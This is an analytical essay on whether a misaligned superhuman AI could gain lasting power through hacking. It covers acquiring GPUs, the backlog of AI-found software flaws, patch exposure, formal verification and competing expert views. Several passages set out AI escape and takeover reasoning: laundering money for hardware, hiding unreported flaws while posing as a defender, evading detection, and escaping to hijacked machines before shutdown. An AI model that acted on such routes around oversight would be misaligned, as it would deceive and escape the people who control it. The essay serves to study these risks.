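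The AI could buy hardware instead of renting it. Based on Rahman's figures for hidden data centres, each H100's worth of equipment would cost about $56,000, so $100 million would buy about 1,800 H100s' worth. No cloud provider could cut off access to this hardware, but someone would have to take delivery of it, install it and keep it running, and police could seize it.

### Small purchases first

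A few dozen GPUs are the easiest to get. Renting 24 H100s costs $48 to $72 an hour, or about $420,000 to $630,000 a year, and each GPU could hold one copy of the 122-billion-parameter model that Air and colleagues used. An AI could earn that much money or steal it in a theft smaller than the famous ones.

Getting thousands of GPUs would probably take weeks or months, because the AI would have to launder more money, recruit people to act for it and deal with many sellers. It can't easily speed this up by paying more people to help, because each one could steal from it or go to the police.

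A cluster big enough to train a model that rivals the best ones is much harder to get. Even with the $3.45 billion that defenders had not frozen after the Binance theft, an AI would be competing for chips with companies that had reserved theirs years ahead, and chip sellers would want to know who it was.

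## How far AI-assisted repair could close the gap

An AI would find it much harder to gain computers, money and access by hacking if defenders had already removed most software flaws. The fifth premise is that they will not manage this before a superhuman attacker exists. To remove a flaw, somebody has to find it, confirm that it is real, write a fix and release it, and then the owner of every affected machine has to install the fix. AI has made finding flaws much faster and cheaper, but it has helped far less with getting fixes installed.

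### Repair in a contest

DARPA, the US military's research agency, held the final of its AI Cyber Challenge in August 2025. The organisers planted 63 flaws in 54 million lines of open-source software, whose code anyone can read and reuse. Seven teams entered programs that had to find and fix flaws without human help. DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025) reports that the programs found 54 of the planted flaws (86%) and patched 43 (68% of all the planted flaws, or 80% of those found). In the semifinal a year earlier, the programs had found 37% and patched 25%.

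A patch took 45 minutes on average. The programs also found 18 flaws that nobody had planted, and wrote patches for 11 of them. Each successful task, such as proving that a flaw existed or fixing it, cost about $152. DARPA's *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation* puts total spending at $359,000, or about $5,000 for each of the 72 different flaws. The cost per flaw is higher than the cost per task, probably because several teams solved the same tasks.

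Google has its own AI tools for this work, Big Sleep and CodeMender. deSouza (2026) mentions both in *Defending Your Enterprise When AI Models Can Find Vulnerabilities Faster Than Ever* but does not say how many flaws they have fixed.

By late 2026, finding flaws had become much easier. The Indian Express' *OpenAI says its AI pipeline found, patched 948 Linux security flaws* (2026) describes an October run in which an unreleased OpenAI model examined the Linux kernel, the core of an operating system that most servers use. The run cost $1.2 million, and the model confirmed 1,724 vulnerabilities within 30 hours by reproducing them. The 948 in the headline are working exploits that give an ordinary user full control of the machine. OpenAI did not report how many of the flaws Linux's developers had fixed. Even at one hour per flaw, checking all 1,724 would take one engineer about 43 working weeks.

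### Why people still check the patches

A patch can stop an attack in a test and still be wrong. Help Net Security's *AI vulnerability patching has a grading problem* (2026) describes a Northwestern University study of 112 real flaws in 84 open-source projects. The researchers ran AI-written patches against tests that each project's developers had written for the real fix. The newest model's patches stopped the program from crashing about 90% of the time but passed the developers' tests only about 61%. One patch stopped a crash in the programming language PHP by rejecting any input that looked unusual, so PHP also stopped handling some requests that it should accept.

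The results were worse for harder flaws. In *Frontier Models’ Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*, Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet asked two models from the first half of 2026 to fix six complex flaws under many different conditions. According to TechRadar's *Shock horror — AI-generated security patches fall short*, the models wrote 6,080 patches, and 26% of them fixed the flaw completely without side effects. About half left at least one way to exploit the flaw, and 4.5% added a new way.

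That average includes trials in which the researchers deliberately gave the models incorrect guidance. The success rate rose to 65% with good guidance and fell to 15.2% with incorrect guidance. A developer who knows the code well can therefore get far more useful patches out of the same model. OpenAI similarly says its AI-written Linux patches can be correct and robust when human experts help improve them. But developers who know the code this well are scarce, and they also have to check the results.

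### Project Glasswing's backlog

In April 2026 Anthropic started Project Glasswing, which gives Mythos Preview to organisations that maintain important software. Anthropic also uses its models to search open-source projects for flaws. It sends some of the results to outside security firms for checking, then reports confirmed flaws to the projects' maintainers. Maintainers can also ask for unchecked reports.

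Anthropic (2026) publishes a running count, and Trail of Bits, a security company, publishes one for OpenAI's equivalent project, Patch the Planet.

| Stage | Project Glasswing, open-source projects, 2 November 2026 | Patch the Planet, autumn 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Possible flaws found | 37,966 | not given |
| Checked by outside firms | 6,376 | not given |
| Reported to maintainers | 5,087 | 2,036 |
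| Fix written | not given | 679 |
| Fix accepted or released | 629 | 466 |

Outside firms had checked only about a sixth of the possible flaws found through Glasswing, and 94% of those they checked were real. Anthropic says human checking is the slowest step in deciding what to report. But maintainers had fixed only 12% of the flaws reported to them, so there is a second backlog after reporting.

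This second queue is getting longer. Coopersmith (2026), in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*, recorded the same count on 22 May, when Anthropic had reported 1,596 flaws and maintainers had patched 97. Over the next 164 days, Anthropic reported about 21 flaws a day and maintainers patched about three. At that rate, maintainers would need almost four years to patch the flaws already reported, even if Anthropic reported no more.

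In May, a serious flaw took two weeks to patch on average, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026). Some maintainers asked Anthropic to report flaws more slowly. Companies patched their own code much faster. Business customers used another Anthropic model to patch more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks, partly because they did not have to wait for outside volunteers.

Critics doubt that all of Glasswing's reports deserve a fix. In *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, Garrity (2026) found that Claude rated 91.5% of a set of findings as serious, while the maintainers rated 51.3% of the same findings as serious. Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026) covers Garrity's later analysis of Anthropic's public ledger. More than a quarter of the ledger's 7,349 entries were duplicates or withdrawn, and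 only 217 counted as fixed, compared with 629 in Anthropic's summary. Anthropic has not explained the difference. Schneier had already complained in June, in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, that Anthropic was withholding the details needed to judge its figures.

Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the widely used data-transfer program cURL, received 45 reports from Anthropic and had examined 34 by early November. Nineteen were not vulnerabilities, and he had confirmed six as minor vulnerabilities. The backlog of dangerous flaws is therefore smaller than the totals suggest. But a maintainer still has to read every report to find the ones that matter, which leaves less time for writing fixes.

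### Bringing a patch along with the report

Patch the Planet, part of OpenAI's Daybreak programme for using AI in defence, sends engineers to open-source projects with proposed fixes as well as reports. Trail of Bits' *Introducing Patch the Planet* (2026) reports that the engineers proposed 64 changes at the start, and that maintainers had already accepted 37. By autumn, maintainers had accepted 69% of all the fixes Patch the Planet had written. This is good evidence that many maintainers can act on a report if somebody else writes the fix.

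However, two thirds of the reported bugs still had no fix. Exame's *OpenAI acelera busca por falhas, mas correções viram gargalo da defesa* (2026) gives slightly earlier figures, for 25 October, with 41 fewer bugs and the same number of fixes. Some of the engineers' patches also caused new problems. Trail of Bits examined more than 130 accepted changes and found 21 mistakes that broke or slowed something that had worked before, though none weakened a security protection.

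OpenAI's *Daybreak* offers defenders $1 billion in credits for using its models. Exame points out that this is subsidised access, not money. Defenders can use the credits to search for more flaws and draft more patches, but the credits do not directly provide people who know a particular project well enough to judge the results.

### A fix that took ten weeks

PHP runs about 70% of websites. Its maintainers had known of a weakness in its memory handling since 2024, but could not find a way to exploit it or a good fix. According to Tom's Hardware's *PHP vulnerability post-mortem reveals bug was known two years ago* (2026), the PHP Foundation has one full-time employee and 14 part-time contractors.

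On 30 July 2026, at the PHP Foundation's request, the security company Calif began examining PHP with OpenAI's model GPT-5.6 Sol. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI says ChatGPT Sol helped uncover critical PHP flaws* (2026) reports that Calif had found a way to exploit a flaw by 11 August. Another company, Wiz, found a related flaw. Either flaw could let an outsider run code on a web server without logging in. The fixes required major changes to PHP and came out on 21 October. Finding the exploit took 12 days, and repairing the flaws and coordinating the release took another ten weeks.

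The flaws did not stay secret that long. An anonymous forum user leaked some details on 20 October. Amazon later found that somebody had tried to exploit the flaws on one of its decoy servers on 17 October, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *PHP2Shell Exploitation Attempt Detected Four Days Before Disclosure*. Nobody knows how that attacker learned of them.

Help Net Security's *AI-found bugs are expected to rise* (2026) describes a five-stage plan that OpenAI drew up after this episode. Researchers and maintainers first build and test a fix. They then give some affected organisations an early warning, bring in governments, extend the warning to others, and keep helping after the release. Warning more people early lets them install the fix sooner but makes a leak more likely. Hackaday's *This Week In Security* (2026) reports that details of a flaw in Java, another widely used programming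 language, leaked in November, so Calif went public early. The fixes came out that afternoon.

Keeping a flaw secret also gives less protection when several people use similar AI models to search the same code. The maintainers of OpenSSH, a program for controlling computers remotely, have seen other researchers independently find flaws that AI tools had already identified. They now plan to release fixes more often instead of saving them up. Help Net Security's *May 2026 Patch Tuesday forecast* (2026) reports that Oracle, a large business software company, has moved from quarterly to monthly security releases for much the same reason.

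### Attacks after a release

Releasing a patch can help attackers, and so can the announcement that comes with it. Programs such as exploit_agent can use the patch to build an attack on machines that have not installed it yet.

For example, a company trying to improve security used an AI research agent to find a flaw in BeyondTrust's software for controlling computers remotely. According to Help Net Security, one group of attackers exploited the flaw within four days of its public disclosure, and five more did so within seven days. They stole data and installed hidden access tools and cryptocurrency-mining programs.

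Attackers moved faster after the PHP release. Cloudflare saw thousands of exploitation attempts in the ten hours before the release, tens of thousands in the 45 minutes after it, hundreds of thousands within two hours, and eventually millions. Root.cz's *Miliony pokusů o zneužití chyby PHP2Shell, úspěšné napadení zatím nikdo nepotvrdil* cites an estimate by the internet-scanning company Censys that more than 34.4 million PHP installations were still vulnerable on 23 October.

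But few of the attempts seem to have worked. Hacktron's *PHP2Shell & October’s critical CVEs, two weeks on* explains that an exploit built for one server rarely works on the next, because each server arranges its memory differently. The main confirmed success was a campaign that took full control of 24 firewalls. Hacktron found that the best closed models could adapt the exploit to a new server in hours, while the open-weight models it tested could not. So most servers were safe mainly because their attackers lacked skill, which would not protect them from a superhuman attacker.

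### How many machines stay exposed

A simple formula shows how the speed of patching compares with the speed of attack. If a share u of machines never get the patch, and half of the rest that are still waiting get it in every period of h days, then the share still exposed t days after the release is

f(t) = u + (1 − u) × 2^(−t/h)

Suppose that 10% of machines never get the patch, and that attackers have an exploit after four days, as in the BeyondTrust case. If h is 30 days, about 92% of machines are still exposed when the attacks begin. If h is three days, the figure is 46%, so faster installation would protect almost another half of the machines.

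| Exploit ready after | Exposed if h is 30 days | Exposed if h is 3 days |
|---|---|---|
| 4 hours | 99.7% | 97% |
| 4 days | 92% | 46% |
| 30 days | 55% | 10% |

Patching ten times faster therefore achieves very little against an attacker who needs only four hours. To protect half the machines by then, h would have to be about three and a half hours. If attackers know of the flaw before the release, as at least one apparently did with PHP, every affected machine is exposed when they start. Help Net Security's *Week in review* (2026) mentions a worse case, in which a suspected Chinese espionage group exploited a flaw in VMware's server management software for more than two months before a fix existed.

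The makers of some products can reach that speed. In October 2026 a researcher showed that an Indian company had generated secret keys so badly that anyone could guess them and use them to certify the identity of any website. Hackaday's *This Week In Security* (23 October 2026) reports that Chrome's developers sent out a block within two hours of the report, and Mozilla's in under three. Modern browsers download such changes automatically. Business software is slower. Microsoft's update service needs a week to reach 90% of company computers, which implies an h of at least two days.

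Companies often have good reason to test updates before installing them. In April 2026, a security update sent some Windows servers into a cycle of restarts. When a software maker repairs flaws faster, everyone who uses the software has more fixes to test. Hackaday's *This Week In Security* of 13 November 2026 reports that Microsoft had released more than 5,100 security fixes so far that year, compared with about 100 a month in 2025. Microsoft attributes the increase to AI.

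One response is to install the most urgent fixes first. Of the roughly 95,000 vulnerabilities added to the public catalogue in 2026, only about 200 had appeared on CISA's list of exploited vulnerabilities by mid-November. Setting priorities this way is sensible against today's criminals, who use few of the flaws available to them. It would work less well against an attacker that could exploit thousands of flaws at once, because CISA lists a flaw only after somebody has used it.

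AI could also shorten the testing. Canonical, which makes the Ubuntu version of Linux, lets some customers install AI-written patches before its engineers have finished reviewing them. These customers can close the gap sooner, but they risk installing a patch that breaks something or does not fully work.

Organisations can also protect machines without patching them. Cloudflare gave all its customers filters that blocked the known attacks on PHP, and the University of Vienna and some French authorities took websites offline until they could install the fix. Both measures can take effect within hours. But filters may miss a new version of an attack, and few organisations can stay offline for long.

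### Machines that never get the patch

However small h is, f(t) eventually falls to u. An attacker targeting a particular company may find it already patched, but one who will accept any machine can keep taking over those that make up u.

For PHP, u may be large. When the flaws became public, 73% of PHP installations were running versions that its developers no longer supported. Hacktron's *PHP2Shell* (2026) reports that the developers published limited fixes for some old versions but none for versions 5.4 to 7.3. Some owners can get a patch from another supplier, so u is probably below 73%. But even if only a tenth of the 34.4 million installations that Censys counted never get a fix, 3.4 million would remain unpatched. Attackers can also learn from the patch for newer versions what is wrong with the old ones.

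Many of these installations are inside other products, and their owners may not know they have PHP. The computer forensics expert Hal Pomeranz, quoted in Help Net Security's *PHP2Shell* (2026), expects many of the installations to stay unpatched forever. Some devices have no maker left to write a patch, or no way to receive one. In November SonicWall told customers to replace a generation of its firewalls immediately. Even if an AI could write perfect patches in seconds, these customers would still have to buy new firewalls.

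OpenAI has asked whether governments or operators should exploit a flaw to patch machines they own but can no longer log in to. Its longer-term idea is to scan the whole internet continuously, then alert the owners of vulnerable websites or patch the sites automatically. Automatic patching could lower u where a patch exists and an outsider can install it safely, but it would require a system with access to huge numbers of other people's machines, which would be an extremely attractive target for a misaligned AI.

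### One flaw left out of fifty

Even careful defenders usually miss something. Suppose that a company has 50 exploitable flaws and that each has a 5% chance of surviving, because a patch was incomplete or somebody forgot a server. If the flaws survive or disappear independently of one another, the chance that at least one is left is

1 − 0.95^50 ≈ 92%

The company has removed about 95% of its flaws, but an attacker who needs only one would probably still get in.

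In practice, repairs often succeed or fail together. A company might install all its updates through one system, for example, so that either all 50 flaws are fixed or none are. If that system has a 5% chance of failing, the company has a 95% chance of being safe, compared with 8% if each repair had its own independent 5% chance of failing. But when the system fails, the attacker has 50 flaws to choose from, and perhaps the same 50 at every other company that relies on it.

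Layers of defence also help, by making the attacker find more than one flaw. If 30 flaws each have a 5% chance of surviving repair, and any one of them is enough, the attacker succeeds 79% of the time. If the same flaws are spread evenly over three layers and the attacker needs one in each, the chance falls to about 6%. Partial repair can therefore protect a layered system quite well.

The 6% depends on the layers failing independently, and they may not. The attackers who took over the 24 firewalls had to combine a PHP flaw with one in Linux, so the layers inside each device made the attack harder. But a firewall is supposed to be a separate layer that protects other machines, and these contained the same faulty PHP code as the websites behind many firewalls. An attacker's skill also makes the failures less independent, because someone who can find an unknown flaw in the first layer is more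 likely to find one in the second.

### Languages that prevent memory errors

Developers would have less to repair if they used memory-safe languages such as Rust and Java, which are designed to automatically prevent certain mistakes in handling memory. In older languages such as C, a program can write past the end of the memory set aside for some data, or use memory it has already given up. Attackers can often use these mistakes to take control of the machine.

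Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) suggests using AI to rebuild old programs in memory-safe languages, which has usually been too much work for people to do on a large scale. This would help with memory errors, which make up about two thirds of the roughly 95 flaws that Anthropic's dashboard lists with an entry in the public catalogue. Many of the affected projects are written in C, so the proportion would be lower in a sample with less C code.

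Such a rewrite would not fix the remaining third. One of the worst flaws on the list is in wolfSSL, an encryption library used by billions of devices. It would have let an attacker pass off a fake website as a bank's. The library checked certificates incorrectly, a mistake a programmer can make in any language.

Memory-safe programs also depend on other software that may be less safe. The Java flaw was in a part of Java itself that uses hand-written machine instructions to decode text quickly. When the text ended in a certain malformed way, the decoder wrote 64 bytes where it should have written at most two. Java then correctly rejected the text, but the decoder had already overwritten nearby memory. A company whose own programs were all written in correct Java could still have been vulnerable.

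### Proving that a program is correct

Formal verification can rule out more kinds of mistake. A developer writes a specification, an exact statement of what the program must do or must never do, and then a mathematical proof that the program meets it. A separate program checks every step of the proof. For the Java decoder, the specification might be that it never writes outside the space set aside for its output. Ordinary testing could try millions of texts and miss the malformed ending, but a proof has to cover every possible text, so nobody could have completed one until they had fixed the mistake.

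Formal verification has required a great deal of labor. Proving the correctness of seL4, a small operating system kernel, took researchers about 20 person-years. In *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026), Anthropic reports that its model Claude has written machine-checked proofs of security properties for 123 open-source libraries, in a project with its partner Theorem. In some cases, Claude first had to fix bugs it found along the way.

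The new proofs are narrow and do not show that the 123 libraries are free of flaws. For example, one set shows only that certain test programs built from a library for RISC-V processors can't crash with a memory error on any input up to a fixed size. These programs do only one thing at a time, and the proofs do not show that the library gives the right answers. The project is still strong evidence that AI has made verification far cheaper.

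A large advantage of AI-written proofs over AI-written patches is that a small, trusted program can check a proof of any length. A patch may be subtly wrong, so a person has to review it. People would still need to read the specification for a proof, but that is usually much shorter than the proof itself, so verification could greatly reduce the backlog of work for human experts.

### Whether a correct program stays correct

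One participant in an online discussion of AI risk argued that a correct program stays correct however clever the attacker is, so computer security is not an arms race that the smarter side always wins. The participant pointed to verified operating systems and compilers (programs that translate code into machine instructions) as evidence that people can write such software without superhuman skill.

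Patching removes the flaws that defenders can find, but a superhuman attacker may be able to find others. A valid proof that a program can't do something rules out every flaw that would let it do that, including flaws no defender has thought of. The proof holds however intelligent the attacker is, as long as its assumptions are true, so the attacker has to look for a false assumption.

The specification may be wrong or incomplete. The developers of The DAO could have proved that its withdrawal step met their specification, and the attacker could still have triggered it many times, because the developers had not thought to forbid that. If the proofs in the Theorem project covered only memory errors, they would not have caught the wolfSSL flaw either. A specification that describes more of what a program should do is also longer, which makes it easier for its writers to make mistakes.

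Most systems also contain parts that nobody has proved correct. A verified kernel may run beside unverified software for the graphics chip, and a proof about a Java program doesn't cover the hand-written instructions beneath it. An attacker can target the weakest part. Verifying the kernel still helps because it can stop an attacker who has taken over one program from reaching the others, but this depends on how the designers divided up the system.

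Proofs about software normally assume that the hardware works as its documentation describes. In 2018 researchers published Spectre and Meltdown, two weaknesses that let one program read another's secrets through side effects of how processors speed up their work. Even software without bugs could be affected. Designers can add such effects to their model of the hardware, but only after they know about them.

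A system can also fail because of how people set it up and use it. The Indian company with the easily guessed keys had used the number 4 as one of its secret keys. A perfect proof of the encryption method would not have helped, because such proofs assume that nobody can guess the key. Even if Binance had verified every line of its signing system, the system might still have approved the thieves' orders, because the thieves used stolen credentials.

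The argument is correct about a single program and the property proved about it, but much weaker as a claim about the world's computers. Another participant in the discussion accepted that security was possible in principle, but did not expect it to become reliable in practice any time soon. The first participant had expected operating systems to have verified security-critical parts within 10 to 15 years. OpenAI's 948 exploits for Linux, the most common server system, show how far it still was from that in October 2026.

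### Safer software later, more danger first

Companies that build AI mostly predict that software will become more secure after a period of greater risk. DeSouza, a senior Google executive, expects developers to build AI checking into their everyday work, and code to become harder to exploit than ever. Until then, he sees a "critical window of risk" in which attackers use AI on software that nobody has strengthened yet. Anthropic also hopes defenders will gain a permanent advantage, but warns of new risks while people find flaws faster than they fix them. These companies sell AI or security services, so they benefit if customers believe both that AI is dangerous and that it is the remedy.

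Defenders have several advantages that should help them gain on attackers in the long run. Developers can search their code for flaws before they release it, while attackers usually have to wait until afterward. Developers can also read the source code, even when attackers can't. One fix can protect every customer, and a proof that code lacks a certain kind of flaw still holds when attackers improve. These advantages are strongest for new software from well-funded companies that can update it automatically, and weakest for old equipment, small projects and software whose owners have forgotten it. New code will also bring new flaws, so defenders have to remove flaws faster than developers add them.

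The evidence for a dangerous transition is strong. In 2026 Anthropic reported about seven flaws for every one that maintainers fixed, and attackers were trying to exploit a flaw in PHP before its patch came out. OpenAI uses the term "Defender's Window" for the period when defenders have the best models and most attackers do not. In June, Anthropic expected many other companies to have models like Mythos Preview within 6 to 12 months. The most important repairs might be finished by then, but old devices certainly won't all have been replaced.

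If companies use the most capable model to find flaws and write patches, and that model is misaligned, it could leave some flaws unreported and use them to break in. A participant in the online discussion warned that such an AI might only seem useful for defence. Machine-checked proofs would partly address this problem, since a simple checker will reject a false proof whoever wrote it. People would still have to write or carefully review the specifications themselves, because a misaligned AI could leave out the property it planned to violate.

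## Which barriers would hold against a far better attacker

Human attackers have hijacked millions of devices and stolen billions of dollars, so it seems that a far better attacker would do much more. The fourth premise, that an AI could gain something lasting before anyone detected and stopped it, depends heavily on this inference. Nobody has seen a superhuman attacker, so the evidence has to come from weaker ones.

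### From easy victims to hard ones

The inference has a gap. Criminals choose the easiest victims, so their success tells us little about the hardest ones. Suppose that each organisation's defences have a difficulty d, and that an attacker with skill s gets in whenever s is at least as high as d. The share of organisations the attacker can break into is then

F(s) = share of organisations with d ≤ s

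Criminal break-ins help to estimate F at the criminals' level of skill. If F is 10% at that level, a far better attacker might get into 12% of organisations or 95%, and the record of criminal break-ins would look the same in either case.

A few cases involve harder targets. Binance says it prevented 57 suspected North Korean attacks in 2026, but another succeeded after months of preparation. GPT-6.2 Astra took over a simulated network that a model released in July had failed to take over, although no person was guarding it. The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes points out that even state-backed hacking groups generally can't keep other such groups out of their systems. These cases suggest that F keeps rising well above the level of ordinary criminals. They don't show how far it rises, and state groups can also use spies and spend years on an attack.

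*Autonomous AI Hacking and the Future of Cybersecurity* divides an attacker's ability into speed, scale, scope and sophistication, and predicts that AI will eventually excel at all four. Speed and scale let an attacker break into more easy targets before anyone reacts, but breaking into hard targets mostly takes sophistication. AI mainly added speed and scale to the AI-assisted attacks of 2026, so they are weak evidence about whether well-defended systems would hold against a more sophisticated attacker.

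### Yudkowsky, Soares and Byrnes

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, expect no barrier to hold for long. According to AI Frontiers' *Summary of “If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies”* (2025), they argue in their 2025 book that if anyone builds superhuman AI, people will lose control of it by default. They compare the contest to chess against a strong computer program. A human player can't predict its moves but can be almost certain of losing.

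In the book's main scenario, an AI called Sable steals its own eight-terabyte weights from Galvanic, the company that developed it. According to SuperSummary's study guide to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Sable then gets 2,000 GPUs through some mix of cryptocurrency theft, bank fraud, blackmail and capacity diverted from existing server farms. This is a modest amount of computing power. Eight terabytes would fill the memory of 100 GPUs with 80 GB each, so 2,000 of them could hold at most 20 copies of Sable. Renting 2,000 H100s at $2 to $3 an hour costs $35 million to $53 million a year, far less than North Korean hackers took through the FaceStealer scheme.

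Sable later breaks back into Galvanic and replaces the weights of a model the company is about to release. Galvanic then unknowingly distributes Sable's design to the public.

The Sable scenario illustrates what Yudkowsky and Soares fear, but it isn't evidence that an AI could do these things. AI in Context's *Differences between the Sable scenario in If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* notes that the book gives Sable some abilities that the most powerful models lack, such as thinking as a single mind across hundreds of thousands of GPUs. In AI in Context's version, the AI runs as many separate copies instead and is still dangerous.

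Byrnes expects a similar outcome for different reasons. He predicts in *Foom & Doom 1* (2025) that superintelligence will come from a new kind of AI that works more like a human brain than like a language model. It would need very little computing power, perhaps one chip or less for each AI of human ability. If so, the memory limits that make hijacked machines poor hosts for today's largest models would offer much less protection. Byrnes mainly expects such an AI to escape onto the internet in a world not very different from today's.

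Byrnes uses the term "free energy" for opportunities to gain power that nobody has taken yet, including chips that nobody has hacked, secured or made too expensive to rent. More competent attackers can find more of these opportunities, so a superintelligence may find many in a network where a human criminal would find none. In his account, the first AI to steal some chips can also use them to go after more.

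One critic replied that weaker versions of the new AI would come first and would need much larger clusters. The critic expects that somebody would use a big cluster to automate large parts of AI research more than a year before anyone could train a superintelligence on a gaming GPU, which would give defenders warning and better tools. Byrnes doubts this would help much, because moderately capable AIs could not use up the opportunities that only a superintelligence can exploit.

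### Narayanan, Kapoor and Hanson

In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor accept that AI will probably keep getting more capable. They deny that it must therefore gain power, by which they mean the ability to change its environment. They think writers on superintelligence give up too early on keeping capable systems from gaining power.

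Their proposals come mostly from ordinary engineering. Auditors can test a system before and during its use, and monitoring can alert people when it behaves unexpectedly. A circuit breaker automatically stops the system when it crosses a safety limit. Under the principle of least privilege, each person or program gets only the access its task requires. Applying that principle more strictly might have hindered the thieves at Binance, who relied on permissions an engineer already had.

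Narayanan and Kapoor also expect that an AI will have to prove itself on minor tasks before anyone trusts it with important ones. A misaligned AI could pass such tests by pretending to behave well. They regard this as an engineering problem, and argue that better AI will also make such deception easier to detect. The forecasters at the AI Futures Project disagree in *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, where they reject the claim that people can make AI safe enough by controlling it without also aligning it.

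Most of these controls apply only while an AI works for somebody. A company can't audit a copy running on a hijacked server. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore put their main defence outside the AI, in better cybersecurity and stronger critical infrastructure, which would also help against human criminals.

The economist Robin Hanson doubts that one AI would get so far ahead of everyone else. In a debate with Yudkowsky, he argued that progress usually comes from many small improvements spread over many organisations, so a single project rarely gets far ahead of the rest. In *AI Risk, Again* (2023), he adds that for this to happen, the AI's owners would have to overlook its sudden growth in power. If he is right, even the best attacker would face defenders with tools nearly as good as its own.

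The recent record in hacking partly supports both sides. OpenAI caught up with Anthropic on The Last Ones within a few months, so no company stayed ahead for long. But a lead of a few months could still matter a great deal if each new generation of models can get into networks that the previous one could not.

### Software the attacker has never seen

Few programs have a machine-checked proof of their security, and some defenders rely instead on the attacker's ignorance of their systems.

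In an old online argument about whether a superintelligence could take over the internet within moments of connecting to it, a sceptic asked how it could find flaws in software it did not know existed. Others replied that it could prepare exploits in advance for common operating systems, browsers and web servers, which run almost everywhere, and that only the speed of its connections would then slow it down. Another participant objected that many computers sit behind a router, so an attacker with an exploit for Windows might still need one for the router.

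A skilled attacker can get past part of this barrier. Mythos Preview could write exploits for Windows without its source code. A bank's private payment program would be harder to attack, because the attacker may have no copy to practise on. Without one, the attacker would have to send test requests to the live system, where a mistake might cause a crash or set off an alarm.

But programmers usually build custom software on top of common parts. The bank's program may run on Linux and use a public encryption library, and a flaw in either could let the attacker bypass the bank's own code. The attacker might also steal the program's source code from the firm that wrote it.

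### Isolated networks

Some organisations keep their most sensitive machines on networks with no connection to the internet. However good an attacker's code is, a person or device has to carry it onto such a network. Stuxnet, a program that researchers discovered in 2010, probably reached an Iranian uranium enrichment plant on portable drives, and it damaged centrifuges there. Peter Williams moved code the other way, taking exploits out of Trenchant's isolated network.

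An attacker who is better at deceiving, bribing or blackmailing employees could therefore cross the gap more often. Narayanan and Kapoor predict that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people at persuading others to act against their own interests. They also point out that in many tests of AI persuasion, the subjects have little or nothing to lose by being persuaded, such as when they are only asked whether they now believe a claim. Such tests can't show whether an AI could persuade an engineer to risk prison. But an engineer may not realise there is any risk, as when the first Binance engineer installed the tampered program.

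Isolation also limits what the attacker gains. Code on an isolated machine can't easily report back or receive new instructions, so its author has to plan in advance for whatever the code might find. An AI could not use an isolated GPU cluster to run copies of itself that worked with the rest of its network. It might still benefit from destroying the cluster or controlling the equipment connected to it.

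### Cryptography

Extra computers barely help against good encryption, so an attacker would need a mathematical discovery instead. A common type of secret key has 128 bits, which allows 2^128, or about 3.4 × 10^38, different keys. If an attacker controlled AI chips equivalent to 15.7 million H100s, Epoch AI's estimate of the world's stock, and each could try ten billion keys a second, trying every key would still take about 70 trillion years.

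AI has begun to make such discoveries. On 30 November 2026 Anthropic published four papers on lattice cryptography, a family of methods meant to resist attack by quantum computers. The Record's *AI 'encryption-breaking' discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say* (2026) reports that an internal Claude model found the results. Three papers support the security of some lattice systems, and the fourth describes a new attack.

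The attack is an algorithm for quantum computers that solves certain lattice problems in quasi-polynomial time. If n is the size of the problem, the number of steps in such an algorithm may grow roughly like

n^(log n)

whereas an exponential algorithm may need about 2^n steps. For n = 1,000, with the logarithm to base 2, the first formula gives about 10^30 and the second about 10^301. These are not the costs of the actual attack, but they illustrate why cryptographers take this kind of improvement seriously.

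The Cryptography Incident Review Group, a panel of cryptographers, then concluded in *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) that the attack does not break ML-KEM or ML-DSA, the US standards for exchanging keys and signing data. The panel expects the attack to improve but advised organisations to continue moving to the new methods. NIST, the US standards agency, said on 3 December that it remained confident in its standards.

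Older methods may be in more danger. The Record's *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat* (2026) reports that separate, unpublished discoveries about cryptography now in use led US officials to urge a faster switch to newer methods, although they saw no immediate and widespread threat.

The current standards therefore stand, but they are secure only if certain mathematical problems are hard. A superhuman attacker that was also a superhuman mathematician might find that one of these problems is not hard. Most break-ins would not require this, because encryption protects data on its way between two machines but not from someone who controls either of them. The Binance thieves, for example, apparently did not need the wallets' secret keys.

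### Speed, stealth and getting caught

An attacker that moves quickly tends to be easier to detect, but moving slowly gives defenders time to change passwords, install patches and look for intruders. A more skilled attacker can move faster without raising its risk of detection. *Autonomous AI Hacking and the Future of Cybersecurity* lists hiding code and evading detection software among the parts of an attack that AI is already automating. An attacker can also buy the detection products its victims use and practise evading them, but it can't practise against a decoy server it doesn't know about.

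Even small risks add up over a large campaign. If each break-in has a chance q of exposing the attacker, independently of the others, the chance that it remains unnoticed after n break-ins is

(1 − q)^n

| Chance of exposure per break-in | Unnoticed after 10 | Unnoticed after 100 | Unnoticed after 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 90% | 37% | 0.004% |
| 0.1% | 99% | 90% | 37% |
| 0.01% | 99.9% | 99% | 90% |

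An attacker that becomes ten times stealthier can break into about ten times as many places at the same risk of detection. Greater skill therefore raises the limit on how many places it can break into secretly, but doesn't remove that limit. The real limit may be lower than this suggests, because defenders can use a single habit, such as the even timing of ARTEX's sign-in attempts, to link break-ins that seem unrelated.

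Being caught is worse for some attackers than for others. If a defence stops 93% of attempts, an attacker that can keep trying has a 52% chance of getting through within ten attempts and a 97% chance within 50. An attacker that is shut down after its first failure has only a 7% chance. People who protect websites usually have to assume that attackers can try again, whereas researchers who design controls for AI systems often assume that a failed attempt has serious consequences for the AI.

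While an AI runs only on its developer's servers, one failed attack could lead the developer to switch it off or retrain it. Once it has copies on hijacked machines in many countries, it may lose only one machine when an attack fails. Detection is therefore most valuable before the first escape, when the AI is also easiest to watch.

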